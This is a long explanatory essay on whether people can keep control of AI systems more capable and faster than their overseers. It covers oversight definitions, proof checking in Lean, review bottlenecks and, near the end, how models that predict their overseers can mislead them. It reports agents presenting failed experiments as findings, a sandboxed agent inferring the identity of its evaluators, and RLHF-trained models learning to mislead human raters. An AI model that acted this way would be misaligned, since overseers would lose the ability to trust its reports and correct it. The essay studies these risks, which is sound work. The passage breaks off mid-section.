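# Human control of AI systems that can model their overseers, and the limits of treating AI as a tool

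## What it means to treat a powerful AI as a tool

Human control of advanced AI is people's ability to keep directing AI systems that outperform them, even at the planning and checking that such direction requires. AI safety researchers study it as a technical problem, while governments face it as a question of who commands a new source of power. Much planning for advanced AI starts from the belief that a state or company will own such a system, give it orders and switch it off at will, as it would with a payroll program or a fleet of trucks.

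Suppose an energy minister orders an AI system to keep every home in the country heated through the winter at the lowest cost. The system plans better than her whole ministry. Within an hour it returns a schedule of several thousand linked decisions about gas purchases, plant repairs and loans to suppliers, with a two-page summary. Her staff read the summary, check the figures they know how to check and find nothing wrong, so she signs the plan. The minister clearly gave the order, but it is harder to say whether she controls what happens next. Nobody in the ministry could have written the plan, and nobody knows which steps they would have refused if they had understood them.

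### What control requires

Writers on AI often warn of losing control without saying what control is. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to "set plausibly attainable goals" that are not a foregone conclusion, and to "reliably achieve those goals", or, in short, setting and getting goals. A goal is a state of the world that someone desires, or a set of states any of which would do. Under this definition, people don't control whether the sun rises, because it rises whatever they do, or whether they win a fair lottery, because no method wins it reliably.

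They call whatever sets the goal an entity, and whatever the entity uses to reach it a system. In the minister's case, the entity is the state, and the system includes the AI planner, the ministry, the gas suppliers and the pipelines. The two can overlap. For example, the United States government set the goal of landing a man on the moon and was also part of the system that achieved it, which had up to 400,000 workers at its height.

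An entity in control has to meet four requirements. It must be able to set goals and change them when they turn out badly. For example, a minister who learns in January that the plan is bankrupting hospitals must be able to replace the goal of "lowest cost". It also needs a working control loop, in which it repeatedly senses, decides and intervenes. The ministry has to find out how the plan is affecting gas stocks and indoor temperatures, choose a response, act, and then check the effect. Deciding well requires a good model of the thing acted upon, a point Chin and colleagues take from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

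Control also requires variety, meaning enough different responses, strong and quick enough, to deal with whatever happens. A boiler too small for a blizzard leaves the house cold however good its thermostat is. The last requirement applies to systems whose parts have goals of their own. Those goals must align well enough with the goals above them, meaning that pursuing one helps to achieve the other, at least where the two interact. A delivery company need not care that a driver is learning the guitar, but it does need to care if a driver who earns a bonus for each parcel delivered scans the barcodes at the door and keeps the parcels.

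Chin and colleagues also write control as a function, f(g, s), which returns "yes" when the goal g is plausible and the system s can reliably reach it. An entity is in control of a goal if it has some system available for which f returns "yes". Being in control of one goal does not imply being in control of another, even one of its sub-goals. The minister may be in control of keeping homes warm but have no control over how much the country borrows to do it. If the same plan has emptied a hospital's budget, the hospital has lost control of at least one of its goals, even though the minister has kept control of hers.

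This definition is broad, and Chin and colleagues accept its odd consequence that people could be in control of what they care about without controlling the AI at all, so long as their goals went on being met. One might object that a child with indulgent parents also gets most of what it asks for, without being in control. The reply has to be that people in control can change their goals and have the new ones met too. If the minister's new order in January works as well as her old one did in October, she has a kind of control that the child lacks. If it works only when the planner would have chosen the same thing anyway, her position is much closer to the child's.

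How hard this is depends on what kind of thing the planner is. A thermostat sets no goals and is only a system. Chin and colleagues are willing to count agentic AI, which acts over many steps with little supervision, as an entity as well as a system because its behaviour is goal-directed. They do not claim that it is conscious. On that reading, the minister's relationship to her planner is roughly like the company's relationship to its driver. A company cannot rewrite a driver's goals, so it uses constraints and incentives, but rules that enforce alignment usually limit what the driver can do when a road is closed. A minister who wants a better plan than her ministry could write has to give the planner enough freedom to find one, and with that freedom it may also find things she would not want.

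### Control, alignment and oversight

An AI system is aligned to the degree that its own aims match those of the people it serves, whether or not they can command it. People often confuse alignment with control, but a system can have one without the other. A planner that shared all the minister's present aims and took no orders would be aligned, but she could not redirect it if her aims changed. If a planner had quite different aims and obeyed because her engineers could cut its power, it would be under control for as long as that threat worked. In the framework of Chin and colleagues, control requires sufficient alignment, but it also requires a working loop and the power to change the goal.

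Watching a system is also different from being able to stop it. According to *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025), regulators who call for "human oversight", including the European Union in its AI Act, use the phrase loosely enough to cover either. Manheim and Homewood reserve "control" for operational measures that people take before or during a system's use to prevent failures. One definition they draw on, from the study of company boards, is "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". They use "oversight" to mean review, either after the event or at the level of policy, that is meant to detect failures, repair them or change future incentives.

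Control and preventive oversight depend on each other. Flagging a strange gas contract prevents nothing unless somebody can then halt it, and the power to halt contracts is useless if nobody can tell which ones to halt. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as the one thing every form of oversight needs. They also distinguish errors that reviewers miss through tiredness or bad luck from errors that reviewers lack the understanding to see. This distinction matters a good deal once a system is very capable, because another review may catch the first type of error, but more reviews of the same kind will not catch the second.

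*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) reaches much the same conclusion from research on how people work with machines. It defines human oversight as monitoring together with intervening, and argues that people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when action is needed and have the causal influence to carry it out. It warns that badly designed arrangements make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so, which creates an illusion of control. The minister's signature may be an example, because she could have refused to sign but had no grounds for refusing.

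Manheim and Homewood use "control" to mean something narrower than setting goals and achieving them. An off switch is control in their sense. If the minister uses it in January, the plan stops, and the homes go cold unless the ministry has kept another way to heat them.

The controller is the person, company or state whose goals the AI system is there to serve. Here the controller is the state, and the minister acts for it. An overseer is a person or system that observes the AI system, judges what it does and can correct or stop it. The minister's auditors and engineers are overseers. If she never looks at the planner herself, her control is only as good as theirs.

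The capability gap is how far the AI system exceeds its overseers at the tasks that matter for overseeing it. A calculator is far better than any accountant at long division, but this isn't a problem because the accountant can repeat the calculation on another machine and knows what a sensible answer looks like. The gap matters when the planner is better than the auditors at predicting a contract's consequences or noticing what an explanation leaves out.

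The overseer model is the AI system's internal prediction of what its overseers know, notice, believe and approve. Even an ordinary task like writing the two-page summary requires something like this, because the system has to estimate what the staff already know and what would confuse them in order to write a summary they can follow. The same estimate would be just as useful for writing a summary that glosses over whatever they are unlikely to notice.

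### The tool assumption

The tool assumption is the belief that an AI system will stay a subordinate instrument of its controller however capable it becomes. People more often rely on it than argue for it. Written out, it has four premises:

1. The system acts only on command.
2. People can judge its work.
3. People can correct it or stop it.
4. Greater capability changes none of this.

All four are true of a crane. It moves when the operator moves a lever, anyone on the site can see where the load went, and a crane that lifts ten times as much responds to its controls just as reliably. Most tools people have used are like this, which is probably why the assumption feels like common sense.

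Software already fits the idea of a tool less well. Chin and colleagues mention the Air Canada chatbot that issued discounts against company policy, and argue that such losses of control don't require anything near superhuman ability. Such a chatbot does limited damage largely because the other premises hold: staff can recognise a wrong discount, and the company can take the chatbot down. Someone could therefore accept that today's systems are manageable on the whole and still doubt that capability changes nothing, which is the claim most of the disagreement is about.

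"Only on command" is also less clear than it looks. The planner turned the minister's one order into thousands of smaller goals that she did not set and has not read. It did only what she ordered, but it chose almost everything about how to do it. With a crane this distinction is trivial, because the operator can foresee what pulling the lever will do. That foresight, more than the machine's obedience, is why people are comfortable with a machine that only follows orders.

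The clearest recent statement of the assumption as an aim is *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), by Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI. It announces a team to build AI that goes far beyond human performance yet remains "a subordinate, controllable AI" that "can't open a Pandora's Box". Suleyman wants humanity to stay "in the driving seat, always" and "at the top of the food chain". He proposes to achieve this by building systems for particular domains, such as medicine and energy, with real restrictions on their autonomy, rather than by trying to control an unlimited system, though this strategy has its own difficulties.

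In the same essay, he concedes most of what a critic would want him to. He distinguishes containing a system (securing and controlling it) from aligning it (making it care enough about people not to harm them). He then asks how anyone will do either with a system meant to keep getting smarter than its builders. He adds that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to do it constantly and forever. No developer, safety researcher or policy expert he has met "has a reassuring answer to this question", and he invites readers to send him a rebuttal.

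That is a candid thing for the head of a large AI company's superintelligence team to publish. It is hard to reconcile with his promise that humanist superintelligence will always serve human interests "regardless of the status of frontier safety and alignment research". Both can hold only if a system confined to one domain never needs the missing answer, and his own best example leaves some doubt about that. Suleyman reports that Microsoft's diagnostic system solved 85% of the Case Challenges in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, very hard cases of which human doctors solve about 20% at most. Anyone can mark that test because the journal's cases come with answers. But a doctor on a ward has no answer key, and she has to decide whether to overrule the system when she would have solved about one such case in five herself. She can order a test to help her decide, and confirming a diagnosis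 often takes less skill than thinking of it. Confining a system to one domain limits how far an error can spread, but doesn't by itself make the error easier for her to see.

### Where the doubt comes from

Doubts about the assumption are about as old as the electronic computer. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 passage in which the mathematician Alan Turing wrote that a thinking machine might come to think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep it "in a subservient position", say by "turning off the power at strategic moments", he expected that the species would "feel greatly humbled". Turing took no position on whether this would work, and people would also need to know when to turn off the power.

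In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), the founder of cybernetics, entirely rejected a belief he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in, and that it must therefore remain subject to them and open to their interference at any time. His evidence was that the checkers programs of the day could beat their own programmers after ten to twenty hours of play and training. This shows that a machine can outdo its maker at a task, but not that its maker cannot stop it, since the programmer could always have switched the machine off.

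Wiener's argument from speed is stronger, and it does not require the machine to be cleverer than anyone. Even if people can eventually understand everything a machine does, they may understand it too late for their criticism to matter. Wiener compared them to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense where his limbs are. He also imagined a bottle factory that its owner has programmed for maximum productivity. It bankrupts him with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. The owner could have switched it off at any time, but he lacked the information that would have made him do so. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere efficiently once the machine has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

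He also argued from slavery. A master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Clever Greek slaves, he argued, must often have ruled their less intelligent Roman owners. This argument is weaker as stated, because the Greek had a life of his own to want back, and whether a machine would have anything similar depends on how people build and train it. But part of the argument holds even without a wish for freedom, because an owner who relies on someone else's judgment and cannot match it will tend to do what that person recommends.

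Wiener described an early version of the overseer model, though he was writing about opponents. He observed that strong players study an opponent's record and play against that opponent's habits rather than against a perfect adversary. Napoleon did this in Italy against the Austrian general Wurmser, whom he knew to be rigid. Wiener thought that the same considerations arise when machines determine policy.

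Five years later, the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the problem its best-known form. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times what the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth to the world, "although the sign is uncertain". It would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

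Vernor Vinge (1993) replied in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that people could not count on having such a machine as their tool, any more than rabbits or chimpanzees can count on having people as theirs. This is a useful corrective to the crane comparison, but it is weaker than it seems because rabbits did not design human beings or choose what to reward in them.

Good gave the condition of docility only half a sentence, and it is peculiar because it makes people depend on the machine's own advice about how to control it. They could use that advice without trusting the machine if they could check it, as a mathematician can check, line by line, a proof she could never have found. Good did not say whether the advice would come in a form that people could check.

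## What people can check when the system is more skilled and faster

I. J. Good wanted a machine docile enough to tell people how to control it. People would then have to check what it told them, and for some kinds of answer they can, however large the capability gap is. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of a manager at Facebook who wants to find a group of 300 users who are all friends with one another. Trying every group of 300 would take far too long, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. But if a system gives her 300 names, her laptop can look up all 44,850 pairs in a moment, and the check is no harder if the system is superhuman.

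The manager is in a worse position if the system reports that no such group exists. She has no list to check, and nobody knows a quick way to verify the claim that works in general. Overseers mostly want to know that something bad is absent. One of the minister's auditors can confirm within minutes that a clause in a gas contract is ruinous if a colleague shows it to him, but if the planner reports that none of its several thousand decisions is ruinous, he has to search them for one that is.

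### Proofs that a small program can check

Mathematicians often use proofs to establish that something does not exist. A proof replaces a search through endless cases with a finite list of steps that someone else can check. People and AI systems can write theorems and proofs as code in the programming language Lean. Its kernel, a small core program, checks the code and accepts a proof only if every step follows from Lean's logical rules, regardless of the author's intelligence or motives.

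On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979, and OpenAI released its own proof later that day. The conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two ways of reducing a square grid of numbers to a single number, called the determinant and the permanent. Both involve choosing one entry from each row and column, in every possible way, and multiplying each set of chosen entries together. The determinant adds some of these products and subtracts the others, while the permanent adds them all. A 3 × 3 grid has six products, but a 20 × 20 grid has more than two quintillion. There are ways to compute the determinant without calculating every product, and Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no similar shortcut.

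Anthropic's paper proves that computing the permanent of an n × n grid by additions and multiplications takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, where c is a positive constant (Computational Complexity, *VP ≠ VNP*, 2026). This bound eventually exceeds any fixed power of n, because n^k equals 2^(k log n). OpenAI's bound is a little lower, with 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to complexity theorist Scott Aaronson's post *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The best known method takes about 2^n operations.

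For 47 years, people had failed to prove Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a 70-page paper and roughly 73,000 lines of Lean before any human mathematician had gone through the argument. Lean's kernel had already checked the proof, so people could rely on it before reading it.

People may not understand a result until long after they can check it, or may need help to understand it. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. The proof came with a Lean certificate. In *Shtetl-Optimized*, Aaronson reported the reaction of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards such a proof for as long as he had known her. She found the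 paper so badly written that it was "impossible to read it without AI help". That is acceptable if an overseer needs to know only that the theorem is true, but not if they need to know why.

### What the checker leaves open

Even a perfect kernel checks only that the proof establishes the statement in the code, so somebody still has to check that this is the statement people wanted. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least three. The code uses natural numbers instead, which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement in the code is false.

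Someone would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. An error that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. For example, if someone accidentally adds a condition that no number can meet, the theorem becomes trivially true and Lean will accept the proof. Xena reports a milder version of the problem in OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers. Of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never said that it did. One of these papers proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the same paper.

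Checking a statement usually takes far less work than checking a proof, but the difference varies a lot. The definitions behind VP ≠ VNP fit into a few paragraphs of a blog post. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that the company Axiom has formalised with AI, needs about 5,600 lines of definitions just to state. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and thought the strongest evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's code proved it. A proof is reasonable evidence against errors that make a statement false, but weaker evidence against errors that make it too easy to prove. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research papers that AI has translated into Lean, also warns that people still need to verify whether the formal statements match the informal ones.

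The kernel is also software, and in 2026 it had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept an invalid proof. It may have others. Running it can also take a lot of computing power. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and he could compile the code only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Still, it is much better to have to trust a small program that thousands of people use and attack than an AI system's good intentions.

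Suppose the minister's planner delivers a Lean proof that no home will run out of gas this winter. The proof is about a model of the country, with assumptions about the weather, the pipelines and whether suppliers keep their contracts. Its definition of "home" may leave out caravans. An official who could never have written the proof can still read the assumptions and object to them, which is much better than reading a two-page summary. But Lean can't check whether a supplier will go bankrupt in January.

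### Work that nobody can mark with a program

Most of what a minister wants from a planner is more like research than like proving a theorem. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested such work by giving an AI agent the central questions of two unpublished papers. One was about the personalities language models take on and how to steer them. The other was how to detect that a table of data has drifted away from the kind a model can handle. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and access to powerful chips. The original authors then graded its papers as they would conference submissions.

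The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, without human help, and had started from hypotheses much like the authors' own. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, badly designed tests, then presented the failures as findings. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no such signal could work.

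No program would have caught that. The code ran and the numbers were right, but the conclusion didn't follow from them. Catching it took someone who knew which other signals were worth trying, as Nguyen did after months on the same question. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers, partly because grading this thorough takes experts days. Ordinary peer review is less reliable. They cite two occasions when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, and the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions.

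The experiment is limited because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. It also tested an easy case, in which the reviewers understood the questions better than the agents did and so could see what was wrong. If a future agent understands a question better than anyone who might grade its work, the grader may struggle to tell a sound but unfamiliar argument from a clever but unsound one. Training the agent on the grader's verdicts may make this worse, because the agent can learn to write what graders accept.

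Overseers who cannot follow a system's reasoning can sometimes wait and judge its results. A doctor who cannot follow a diagnosis can see whether the patient recovers, and a ministry can see whether homes stay warm. This works well when people make a decision often, see its effects quickly and can undo it, but badly for something like a thirty-year contract.

### Whether computer science rules control out

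Some writers go further and think that checking a superintelligent system is impossible in principle. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), which Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published in a journal in 2021, bases this claim on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually halt or run forever.

Turing's argument starts by assuming that someone has written a program, Halt, that correctly determines whether any program halts on a given input. Someone could then write a second program, Contrary, which reads the text of any program and uses Halt to check whether that program halts when given its own text. Contrary runs forever if Halt's output is that the program halts, and stops if the output is that it runs forever. When Contrary is given its own text, Halt's output about it is wrong in either case, so Halt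 cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that to contain a superintelligent system perfectly, people would need a procedure that determines whether running a program would harm anyone, so that they could block the program if it would.

1. Suppose there is a program, Harm, that reads any program and its input, always finishes, and always answers correctly whether running them would harm people.
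2. Take any program T and any input I, where the question is whether T ever halts on I.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I in a sealed simulation, where it can do no damage, and then, if that run ever finishes, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people if T halts on I, and otherwise it harms nobody.
5. So Harm's answer about the new program also settles whether T halts on I. Since T and I could be anything, Harm would solve the problem that Turing proved no program can solve, and Harm cannot exist.

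The proof is correct, but it has little to do with superintelligence, since it applies just as well to payroll programs. No program can correctly determine, for every possible payroll program, whether it will ever pay someone a negative salary, yet companies run payroll programs that never do. An employer only needs to know this about the program it uses, and it can choose one simple enough to check.

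The fact that no checker works for every program doesn't imply that some program defeats every checker, let alone that a particular program does. A program that prints a greeting and stops, for example, is easy to verify. A checker can also be perfectly safe if it may return "cannot tell" and people refuse to run any program that gets that result. It will reject some harmless programs, including many of those described in step 3, but nobody needs to run them.

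No procedure can decide every mathematical statement either, but Lean could still check a proof of VP ≠ VNP because Anthropic's model supplied the proof along with the theorem. A developer could likewise require a system's designer, human or AI, to supply a proof that the system is safe. Undecidability means only that no one will be able to find such a proof for some safe systems.

Two practical obstacles support the pessimists more than the theorem does. The first is that nobody designed today's large models to be easy to verify. Training sets billions of numbers whose combined effect nobody wrote down or can easily read. The second is that harm, unlike a negative salary, has no definition that a checker could apply. Whether a gas contract harms people depends on the weather, on other countries and on what counts as harm. People can feasibly prove that the planner never exceeds its borrowing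 limit if a separate, simple program approves every loan. But to prove that the planner never harms anyone, they would need a model of the world that they had reason to believe.

### More situations than responses

Even an overseer who judges every situation correctly needs enough different responses to choose from. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby made this requirement precise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) with his law of requisite variety. He used a table, which here would have a row for each possible situation, a column for each response the overseer could make, and the outcome in each cell. The law assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so the same response to two different situations always produces two different outcomes. However she chooses her responses, the number of distinct outcomes is then at least the number of situations divided by the number of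 responses.

Suppose an overseer must assign one of 20 possible responses to each of 1,000 situations, and the same response always leads to different outcomes in different situations. Whatever her strategy, she has to use at least one response for 50 or more situations, because 1,000 divided by 20 is 50. Those situations then lead to at least 50 different outcomes. To get the same outcome every time, she needs 1,000 responses.

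Most of the argument about control depends on whether Ashby's condition holds, which is that the same response gives different results for different problems. A fire alarm breaks this condition. Someone in charge of a building with 1,000 rooms can sound one alarm and everyone leaves, no matter which room is on fire. An off switch similarly stops the planner, no matter what it was about to do. A weak overseer with an off switch is therefore much better off than Ashby's arithmetic might suggest, as long as she can accept the planner being stopped. In January the minister can't accept that, because she needs the heating on, and keeping it on requires responses that fit the particular problem.

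Fifty outcomes also need not be a problem, because a goal can include many of them. The minister may not care whether living rooms are at 19 or 21 degrees. It becomes a problem when the planner creates situations faster than the ministry can create responses, and some of the outcomes the ministry can't prevent are unacceptable. A ministry can add responses by hiring people, writing rules in advance or installing automatic controls, and most large organisations have done all three. It can also hand the job to another AI system, but someone then has to oversee that system.

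### A chief executive who lives too slowly

Speed makes the shortage of responses worse. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, makes the case in *Control Inversion* (2025). He holds that meaningful human control requires five properties:

- *comprehensibility*, meaning that people can understand what the system is doing and why
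- *goal modification*, meaning that they can change what it is trying to achieve
- *behavioural boundaries*, which mark what it may not do
- *decision override*, which lets people reverse a particular decision
- *emergency shutdown*.

The minister would need to follow the planner's reasoning, replace its goal of "lowest cost" with a better one, forbid it to borrow abroad, cancel a single contract and stop everything if necessary. The planner's speed makes some of these harder than others. She can set boundaries in advance, and a bank can enforce a borrowing limit in milliseconds without understanding any plan. An automatic cut-off can also work at machine speed if someone can specify the trigger beforehand. But to override a decision, or to see that the goal itself was a mistake, a person has to notice the problem, understand it and act in time.

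Aguirre illustrates this with a chief executive whose fast-growing company runs fifty times faster than she does. While she sleeps for eight hours, the company does 400 hours of work, or ten forty-hour weeks. A one-hour meeting lasts fifty company hours, so the figures on the first slide are more than a working week old by the end. A company year passes in about a week of her time. If the company takes a month to settle a rival's lawsuit, she has a little over half a day to hear of it, understand it and decide.

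The slow executive's control of her company can go wrong even if everyone in it wants what she wants. Her employees still have to choose which of the week's thousand decisions to bring her, compress each one into a few sentences, and guess what she would say about the rest. If they wait for her, their competitors overtake them. Aguirre adds that in practice control is also adversarial, because people are up against something faster and more strategic than they are. Unlike the problem of the slow executive, that claim depends on the system having aims that conflict with people's own.

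A natural reply is that people already control organisations they do not understand in detail. The chief executive of a company with 100,000 employees does not know what most of them are doing. A board of directors may meet on only four days a year, and voters in many countries choose a national government once every four or five years, yet few people conclude that boards and electorates have no control.

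Boards and voters can control organisations that move faster than they do, but they don't do it alone. Between board meetings, auditors, managers, regulators and creditors watch the company at roughly the speed at which it moves. Between elections, courts, legislators and journalists do the same for the government. These people are about as clever as those they watch, and they often have something to gain from exposing them. A large fraud also usually requires many employees to keep quiet, and any of them may tell somebody. The board can rely on a few measures, such as profit and debt, because other people have checked whether the figures are accurate.

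Boards and voters can rely on overseers who match the organization in speed and ability and answer to them. Aguirre's executive has none, because everyone who could keep up with her company works inside it and everyone outside lives at her pace. If an AI system works as fast as that company, only other AI systems could oversee it in this way.

She could also slow the company down. If the minister's plan contains 3,000 decisions and each takes ten minutes to check, one official would need 500 hours, or twelve and a half working weeks, and the winter would be nearly over. Twenty-five officials could finish in half a week, but each would see only 120 decisions, and the danger may lie in how the decisions combine. It would be better to hold only the decisions that nobody can undo and let the rest go ahead. If there are 60 of those, one official can read them in ten hours. The ministry would then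 need a reliable way to tell which decisions cannot be undone, and it should not rely solely on the planner for this.

Aguirre expects competition and economic pressure to work against such delays. He may well be right, but people could still choose to delay. He also allows that controlled superintelligence might be achievable through formally verified systems that developers build with extreme care and make more capable only gradually. He thinks this would require reversing current practice almost completely.

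### How much of the work people still read

Software companies are a good place to study what happens when code is written faster than people can review it, because they record who wrote and who reviewed each change. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, and a colleague reviews it before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), follows 802 developers at one company whose technology chief told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

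The developers met the target in the tenth month. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from about 21 in early 2025 to about 44 in April 2026, and by then AI had written around 90% of them. Total pull requests tripled, but the number of reviewers grew only by half, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
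| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. This suggests that the company had a more or less fixed supply of careful human attention, and that the extra work did not receive it.

The available measures showed no harm. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was also no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same project than a new feature. For routine changes, much of the old reviewing may have been a waste of time. But He and colleagues point out that their measures miss undiscovered defects, incidents, and code that becomes hard to maintain. They also regard the company as close to a best case, with generous budgets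 and many new projects. Low reversal rates are reassuring about mistakes that show up quickly when people use the product, but they are much weaker evidence about flaws that do their damage a year later.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion about volume, but is mixed on how much effort review takes. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub, the largest public site for sharing code, receive no review, and that AI agents do most of the reviewing that does occur. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no extra rounds after adjusting for the author, the month and the size of the change, although AI-written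 changes took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to approval.

The companies that build the most capable systems face the same problem. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. Anthropic also reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. "Led" here means that Claude completed most of a task from a general request, while a person supervised, corrected and approved the result. A person can supervise, correct and approve work without understanding it. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if its staff cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

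Some researchers have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. This seems right, at least for code, and it makes the shortage of experts' time the more urgent problem. An expert might be able to understand any given change but have time to read only one in fifty.

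Organisations that lack the time to check everything have long checked a sample instead. A tax office doesn't have to read every return closely if people know that it may read theirs. Bodkin and colleagues propose something similar for AI companies. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research or engineering and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If nobody could, the company would have to pause that work, and any release that depended on it, until somebody understood it.

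When failures are common, a company can detect them with relatively few audits. If a share p of its projects would fail such an audit, and auditors choose n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the failures are independent. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of catching one. If one in twenty would fail, the same chance takes 90 audits. A company could carry out either number, and would learn quickly that its staff had lost track of what they were building.

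If one decision in 10,000 is disastrous, auditors would have to check about 46,000 decisions at random to have a 99% chance of finding one. They can do better by first checking large loans, changes to security systems and irreversible decisions. But this works only if they know what a dangerous decision looks like, and a system that plans better than they do may find dangerous ones that look ordinary.

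## How a system that predicts its overseers weakens their tests

Auditors who search a plan for dangerous decisions have to guess what such decisions look like. If the planner has a model of its overseers, it can guess which decisions will look dangerous to them. That model affects both the planner's training and the tests people rely on to detect failures in that training.

### Why a useful system predicts its overseers

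The minister's order to keep every home heated at the lowest cost leaves out nearly everything she wants. The cheapest way to obey it might be to cut off every factory in the country until April. A planner that did this would have followed her words but been useless to her. To do what she meant, it has to predict, as good civil servants routinely do, what she would say about plans she has never thought of.

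Language models learn much of their ability to predict overseers before anyone gives them an order. Developers first train them to predict the next word in enormous amounts of human writing, and what people write depends on what they know and believe. For example, a model continues a patient's letter to a doctor more accurately if it keeps track of what the patient has misunderstood. Later, when people or programs grade the model's answers, predicting the graders also helps it get higher grades.

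Developers can't simply remove the ability, because the planner needs it even to write a summary that the ministry's staff can follow. They can try to withhold facts such as who the overseers are and how they run their tests, but capable agents can work some of this out. In April 2026 UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reported that it had put an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred a human operator's identity and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

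The planner could use its overseer model to give the minister what she wants, or just to get her signature. Both aims usually lead to the same plan, since she signs most good plans and refuses most bad ones. The plans differ when she would sign a bad plan by mistake, or refuse a good one because she did not understand it. Overseers can tell which aim the planner has only from those cases, which are the ones they judge worst. Even a system that could not predict this particular minister accurately could predict that busy people skim what they read.

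### Training on approval

Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a sample of the model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to imitate their ratings. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

A rating reflects both the quality of the answer and the rater's error, so choosing the highest-rated answers selects for favourable errors as well as good answers. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, then on average half of a top-rated answer's advantage over the mean comes from error. Error accounts for a larger share when the system is near the limit of its ability, because the quality of its answers can hardly rise but raters' errors in its favour still can.

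*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this by comparing small language models before and after such training. Some of the models read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly 3,700 words), chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for their choice. Another wrote programs to solve assigned problems. The researchers knew which answers and programs were correct, because several people had worked out the answer to each question without a time limit, and each program was checked with an average of 34 tests.

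The evaluators had less information. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each question, and ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them whether the model had produced an output before or after the training.

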